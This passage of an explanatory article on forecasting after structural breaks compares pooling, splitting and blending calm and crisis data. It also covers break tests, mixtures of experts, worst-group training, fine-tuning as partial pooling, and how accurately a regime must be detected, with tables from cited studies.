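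When the forecaster is estimating an average and the noise is the same before and after the change, the formula for the best share of old data in the training window reduces to σ² ÷ (2 × n₁ × δ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n₁ is the number of new observations and δ is the gap between the old and new averages. With 50 new observations and a gap of 0.3σ, the best share is 11%, or about six old observations. With a gap of 0.15σ, it is 44%, or 40 old observations. With a gap of 0.1σ or less, the forecaster should use all the old data. The best share rises roughly in proportion to the number of inputs.

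Noise matters because crises are usually noisier than calm periods. If admissions varied twice as much on crisis days, the gap in the hospital example would have to exceed about 0.30 calm-day standard deviations, even with 50 independent days.

Pesaran and Timmermann then simulated series of 100 observations with a break after the 75th. The table gives the average squared error of each method relative to a model trained on all 100.

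| Training data | Small change in a coefficient | Large change | Only the noise increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only, known break date | 0.750 | 0.369 | 1.174 |
| New data only, estimated date | 0.863 | 0.400 | 1.207 |
| Calculated share of old data, estimated date | 0.876 | 0.429 | 1.191 |
| Average over many windows, no date | 0.791 | 0.563 | 1.038 |

Even the "small" change moved a typical forecast by more than σ, which is large by the standard of the splitting rule. This is why 25 new observations were enough. Having to estimate the date of the break reduced the gain from 25% to 14%. The method that calculated the best share of old data did slightly worse than dropping the old data, because it also had to estimate the size of the change. Averaging forecasts from windows of many lengths requires neither estimate. It was the best practical method after the small change but the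 worst after the large one.

The results of later comparisons also depend on the kind of change. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) found that no single method worked best across 60 macroeconomic series with breaks. In the simulations in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), a well-chosen shorter window reduced relative error by at least 0.28 compared with the full sample, but only when the relation had changed.

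A standard statistical test for a break is too lenient for this purpose because it can detect changes too small to make splitting worthwhile. In *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, Boot and Pick (2019) developed a test of whether the gap exceeds the break-even point. For a break at a known date, the test divides the squared observed gap by σ²(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) and requires a result above 7.00, compared with 3.84 for the standard test. The hospital would need to observe a gap of about 0.38σ with 50 independent crisis days, or 1.33σ with four. In a large set of macroeconomic and financial series, Boot and Pick found that breaks relevant to forecasting were two to three times rarer than a standard test suggested, and that forecasts using only those breaks were more accurate.

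### The best blend

A forecaster does not have to choose between pooling and splitting. If the crisis average gets a weight of w and the calm average gets the rest, the expected squared error is

w² × σ²/n₁ + (1 − w)² × (δ² + σ²/n₀)

The first term comes from noise in the crisis average, and the second from the gap and the noise in the calm average. The sum is smallest when

**w = (δ² + σ²/n₀) ÷ (δ² + σ²/n₀ + σ²/n₁)**

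*Data enriched linear regression* (Chen, Owen and Shi, 2013) derives this formula for combining a small, reliable sample with a large, possibly biased one. The problem arose with consumer panels at Google. When δ is zero, the weight is n₁ ÷ (n₀ + n₁), which is the same as pooling, and as δ grows the weight approaches 1, which is the same as splitting.

| True gap | Weight on the crisis average, 50 independent days | Weight, four independent episodes |
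|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 0.15σ | 54% | 9% |
| 0.5σ | 93% | 50% |
| 1σ | 98% | 80% |

The weight on the separate average also equals the blend's squared error divided by the separate average's squared error. With 50 independent days and a gap of 0.15σ, the pooled and separate averages are about equally accurate, and the blend has about half the squared error of either.

There is a limit to how much calm data can help. Chen and colleagues show that a second sample, however large, is worth at most σ²/δ² extra observations from the first, where δ is the gap between the two. That is 100 observations if the gap is 0.1σ, but only four if it is 0.5σ. Four more observations help a lot when only four crises are on record, but hardly at all when there are 500. Allain and Kogelbauer partially pooled 17 crisis months, giving the overall average the weight of 24 months. By the same formula, this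 amounts to assuming a gap of roughly 0.2σ.

### Estimating the gap

All these formulas require δ, which has to be estimated from the same scarce crisis data. The observed gap tends to overstate δ. With four independent episodes, chance alone would typically produce an observed gap of 0.50σ even if the regimes were identical, and that equals the break-even value. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024), a review, likewise notes that the size of a recent break may be unclear even when its date is obvious. It concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose a window or a set of weights.

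Chen and colleagues used simulated samples of 100 and 1,000 observations to compare several ways of choosing the weight from the data. Testing for a gap between the samples, then either pooling them or keeping them separate, had the largest worst-case error. Putting the estimated gap into the formula had the smallest. No method beat using the small sample alone at every size of gap.

For larger regressions, with at least five coefficients, Chen and colleagues proved that a suitable blend has a lower expected error than the small sample alone, however large the gap. In simulations with ten coefficients and no gap, the small sample alone had three to five times the error of the ideal blend, while a blend with an estimated weight had 1.15 to 1.24 times the ideal blend's error. But the proof requires independent errors and at least ten more observations than coefficients, which a record of four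 crises does not provide.

### Recent tests of splitting

*FACTS-MAS* (2026) combined several forecasts and found no benefit from choosing their weights separately for each regime rather than pooling all regimes. Eight weeks ahead, the error was 4.468% either way. Thirteen weeks ahead, it was 6.987% with regime-specific weights and 6.826% with pooled ones. The data contained only one substantial episode of the unusual regime, so dividing them by regime was nearly the same as dividing them by date. The system also falls back on pooled weights whenever a regime has fewer than 13 observations.

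Splitting the data by regime also makes testing harder. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a study of Canadian unemployment and inflation, looked for the best model for each regime at four forecast horizons. For the COVID-19 shock, three of the four horizons had fewer than three test points.

Data are less scarce in retail. *Beyond Model Ranking* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 60,000 sales series. Its "regimes" are patterns of demand, such as many days without a sale, rather than periods of calm or crisis. Separate models reduced the differences in bias between regimes when training minimised squared error, but increased them when it minimised absolute error. A likely reason is that a model trained to minimise absolute error learns to predict the median. For a product that sells on fewer than half of all days, the median is zero, and a separate model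 can learn to predict exactly zero.

### Regime inputs, mixtures and corrections

An alternative to training separate calm and crisis models is to train one model with the regime as an input. In a linear regression with ten other inputs, a yes-or-no crisis variable adds one coefficient, whereas a separate crisis model needs eleven. The single model estimates the crisis level from crisis data and the coefficients on the other ten inputs from all the data. If the model only estimates an average, it has no other coefficients to share, so adding the crisis variable is the same as training separate models.

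A *mixture of experts* trains several models together with a small network, the gate, that sets how much weight each model gets in a given case. The models can specialise without anyone fixing the regimes in advance, but each one still needs data for its specialty.

In *Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting*, Ye and Borde (2026) compared these approaches on 1,027 American shares from 2018 to 2025, using networks of similar total size. The regime information was the recent volatility of the market and of each share. As a compromise, they also trained a pooled network, froze it, and then trained four small networks to correct its forecasts. A penalty on large corrections kept the result close to the pooled forecast, much as partial pooling pulls a group's average toward the overall average.

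The table shows how well each method ranked shares by volatility over the next five days (1 is perfect) and how many of 30 training runs failed badly.

| Method | Rank correlation | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled network | 0.5421 | 3 |
| Pooled network with the regime as an input | 0.5378 | 30 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.5413 | 24 |
| Pooled network with blended corrections | 0.5469 | 0 |
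| The same, without regime information | 0.5466 | 1 |
| Pooled network with one correction per volatility group | 0.5447 | 1 |

The ordinary mixture ranked shares no better than a model trained on pooled data. The corrections improved the rankings, but almost all the improvement remained when Ye and Borde removed the regime information, so the gain came mainly from the design of the network. Blending the corrections worked better than choosing one by volatility group. Results for 1,552 Japanese shares were similar.

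The blended corrections had their largest advantage over the pooled network in the COVID-19 crisis, at 0.0322 compared with 0.0048 overall. Judging from the dates of the training windows, the networks used in those months were fitted to data from before 2020, so better crisis data cannot explain the larger advantage. Data from individual shares that were volatile in calm markets may have substituted for crisis data, or the corrected network may have been more stable.

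Another option is to learn which of a few different types of model to trust, which takes less crisis data than training a new one. *Risk-Sensitive Specialist Routing for Volatility Forecasting* (2026) found that a recurrent neural network was best for all six assets tested when volatility was low, while older statistical models did better when it was high. The paper's combined forecast had the lowest error overall, mostly because of its results in volatile periods.

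### Heavier weights for crisis examples

A model can also train on all the data but give each crisis example more weight. When estimating an average, the right weight gives the same result as the best blend. In the hospital example with a gap of 0.15σ, each crisis day should count about 22 times as much as a calm day if the 50 crisis days are independent, but less than twice as much if correlation makes them worth only four independent days. Ignoring that correlation would therefore give a few epidemics far too much influence.

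In *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (2011), Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich derived such weights for data before and after a break. Boot and Pick found that, over a wide range of breaks, a weighted forecast of this kind was more accurate than one based only on data from after the break, but when the break was small it was less accurate than one based on the full sample. The gain can be modest, as it was for the Austrian COVID-19 models that gave recent patients more weight.

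*Worst-group training* adjusts the weights automatically. It divides the examples into groups and minimises the average error of the worst-performing group, rather than the average error over all examples. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains the method and applies it to language models.

The method can fail if a flexible network memorises its training data, because every group's training error is then zero. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), earlier research found that such networks do well on the worst group only with strong regularisation, which limits how closely they fit the training data. Memorisation is a serious risk when the data contain only four crises.

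Worst-group training can also make a model much worse in calm periods to make it slightly better in crises. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of calm days and 30% of crisis days, and another on 16% and 29%. Worst-group training selects the second because its crisis error is one point lower, even though its calm error is six points higher. Measuring *regret*, the error beyond what the best possible model would make, avoids this if crises are simply harder to predict. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, proved that training for the worst case can leave far more regret than necessary, by a factor that depends on the number of inputs. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) adds that for small shifts there is often little reason to abandon ordinary training. Both papers study general shifts in the data, not calm and crisis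 groups, so a hospital or bank would still have to test worst-group training on its own crises.

### Fine-tuning as partial pooling

Fine-tuning also blends calm and crisis data. Suppose the model estimates an average, and each small step covers 5% of the remaining distance from the calm average to the crisis average. After 15 steps, the crisis average has a weight of 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵), the best blend for a gap of 0.15σ and 50 independent days. If the steps continue indefinitely, the result is a separate model. Stopping early therefore acts as partial pooling. This is consistent with the success of short fine-tuning in the French lockdown and of models adjusted to each type of hospital in Toronto.

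An estimate from a large sample of a different population sometimes beats one from a small sample of the target population. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026) forecast European company data with a coefficient estimated from either a small European sample or a larger American one. The American coefficient did better in seven of eight test years. It stayed between 0.34 and 0.48 over those years, while the European one ranged from 0.02 to 0.34. The paper compares regions rather than calm and crisis periods, but the same trade-off applies to crisis models, between the noise of a small sample and the bias of a larger, less relevant one.

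### How often the regime must be recognised

A good crisis model still has to run on the right days. Suppose it saves G units of error on each crisis day when it replaces the ordinary model, and costs L units on each calm day when a false alarm triggers it. If crises make up a share u of days, and a detector is right on a share a of both calm and crisis days, using two models beats using one only if

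**a > (1 − u) × L ÷ [(1 − u) × L + u × G]**

| Saving on a crisis day compared with the loss on a calm one | Crises on 5% of days | Crises on 20% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 95% | 80% |
| Twice as large | 90% | 67% |
| Five times as large | 79% | 44% |

The requirement is strictest when crises are rare.

In the simulations in *Frequentist forecasting in regime-switching models with extended Hamilton filter* (2025), a model identified the second of two regimes in roughly 70% to 90% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 87% to 92%. If crises occurred on 5% of days, a detector with those rates would be worthwhile only if the benefit of using the crisis model on a crisis day were about two to three times the harm of using it on a calm day. The simulated regime was also much more common than a crisis, and nobody could leave it once they entered, which made it easier to track.

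Models also have more trouble telling regimes apart when they are similar, as *On Bayesian Filtering for Markov Regime Switching Models* (2024) found. A gap of 0.5σ is just enough to justify a separate average based on four crises. But with that gap, one day's admissions would identify the regime correctly only 60% of the time, if calm and crisis were equally likely and the hospital had no other information. Ten days of independent figures would raise that to 79%, but a 12-day crisis would be almost over by then.
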